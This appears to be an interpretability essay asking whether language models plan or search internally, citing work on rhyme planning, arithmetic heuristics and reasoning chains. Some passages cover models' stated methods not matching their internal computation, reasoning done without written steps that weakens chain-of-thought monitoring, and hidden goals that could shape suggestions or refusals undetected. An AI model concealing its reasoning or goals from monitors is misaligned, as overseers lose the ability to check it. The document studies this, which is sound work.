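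Ordinary training may also put little pressure on a model to plan. During this training, each prediction is based on the real text so far. If the model fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the text still supplies "an", so the next prediction doesn't suffer. A model trained by reinforcement on its own outputs must continue from its own mistakes, so Hanna and Ameisen think it may face more pressure to plan, though they did not test this. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in models with additional training to follow instructions, but that training differs from ordinary prediction in many ways.

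The planning found in language models seems to consist of separate skills. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when the model answers questions. Wentworth's argument for general-purpose search predicts a planning procedure shared across goals. These results are evidence against this, at least in models of this size. More capable models could still use a shared procedure for harder tasks that these models can't do.

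### Arithmetic by many heuristics

Language models can do arithmetic without a general procedure. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that models use a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons follow simple rules, such as favouring answers within a certain range or with a certain pattern of digits. No neuron has to compute the answer, because enough of the rules favour the correct number.

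Lindsey and colleagues also found that Haiku uses two sets of features to add 36 and 59. One set estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works like a memorised table and indicates that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A model's written account of its method is therefore poor evidence about what happened in its activations.

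The entry for 6 and 9 in this table is also active outside written sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, because the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. Replacing it with the entry for 9 and 9 changes the prediction to 1998. A component can therefore work across very different contexts and still be a lookup table, which is a reason to be cautious about treating reuse as a sign of search.

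The choice of "rabbit" could work the same way. The word rhymes with "grab it" and is associated with carrots, and those two associations might be enough to make it the leading candidate. The model would then be planning in the sense that it picks an end word and writes towards it, but it would pick that word by heuristics.

### Harder problems without written steps

The models in these studies are far behind the strongest models of late 2026, which do more computation in their activations. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out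 any steps. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that the ability to solve problems without written steps improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture.

The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) mentions a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once. Vendrov's argument about search, that a transformer cannot feed a layer's result back into that layer, would not apply to such a model.

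These results show a growing capacity for internal computation, but they do not show that this computation is search. A model can solve a long problem by a chain of deductions, each following from the last. Lindsey and colleagues traced a short chain in Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represents Texas and then Austin, without comparing alternatives. Replacing the Texas features with those for California makes it answer Sacramento. The regression transformers, which improve an estimate by steps of gradient descent, also compute a great deal internally without comparing plans.

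Written reasoning does not seem to follow a long internal plan, at least in the models tested so far. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to look for later reasoning steps in models' activations and found that the models planned only a short way ahead. As evidence in the other direction, Maar and colleagues point out that when an experimenter biases a model towards a wrong answer, the model often writes reasoning that justifies it, so something about the answer must have been settled before the reasoning began. However, a model could hold an answer in advance without having planned the steps towards it.

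### Rival words and the missing objective

Haiku's couplet comes closest to supporting the third claim, that a network compares alternative plans. "Rabbit" and "habit" are both active before the line begins, and when researchers suppress "rabbit", Haiku ends the line with "habit". But the same would happen in a network that simply wrote towards whichever word was most active. To compare plans, a network would have to use some information about where each word leads, such as whether a sensible line can end in it. In the chess network, researchers found information about the follow-up to each of two moves, but nobody has found a draft of the "habit" line in Haiku while it was preparing to write the "rabbit" line.

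One could test this with first lines whose most obvious rhyme is hard to work into a sensible second line. If the model evaluates the lines that its candidate rhymes would lead to, the obvious word should be active at first, then be replaced by a better fit before the model starts writing the second line. If the model chooses rhymes by association alone, it should keep the obvious word and write a bad line.

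To test the fourth claim, an experimenter would need to find what ranks the candidates. The rhyme features are the closest thing found so far. They help to determine which words become candidates, and changing them makes the model find a new word and sometimes a new way of leading up to it, much as a route planner responds to a new destination. But the sound comes from the first line of the poem, so changing these features resembles moving the cheese in the maze network. The features specify which sound to match, but they don't make the model rank a line that rhymes above one that doesn't. The fifth claim therefore remains untested here too.

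The goals that matter for safety would be even harder to locate, because they may not correspond to any single word. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a hidden goal might influence what a model suggests or refuses to do without producing any single token that reveals it. An experimenter would then have to trace the causes of the whole suggestion or refusal back through the network. Hanna and Ameisen think this is possible with existing methods, but few researchers have tried it.
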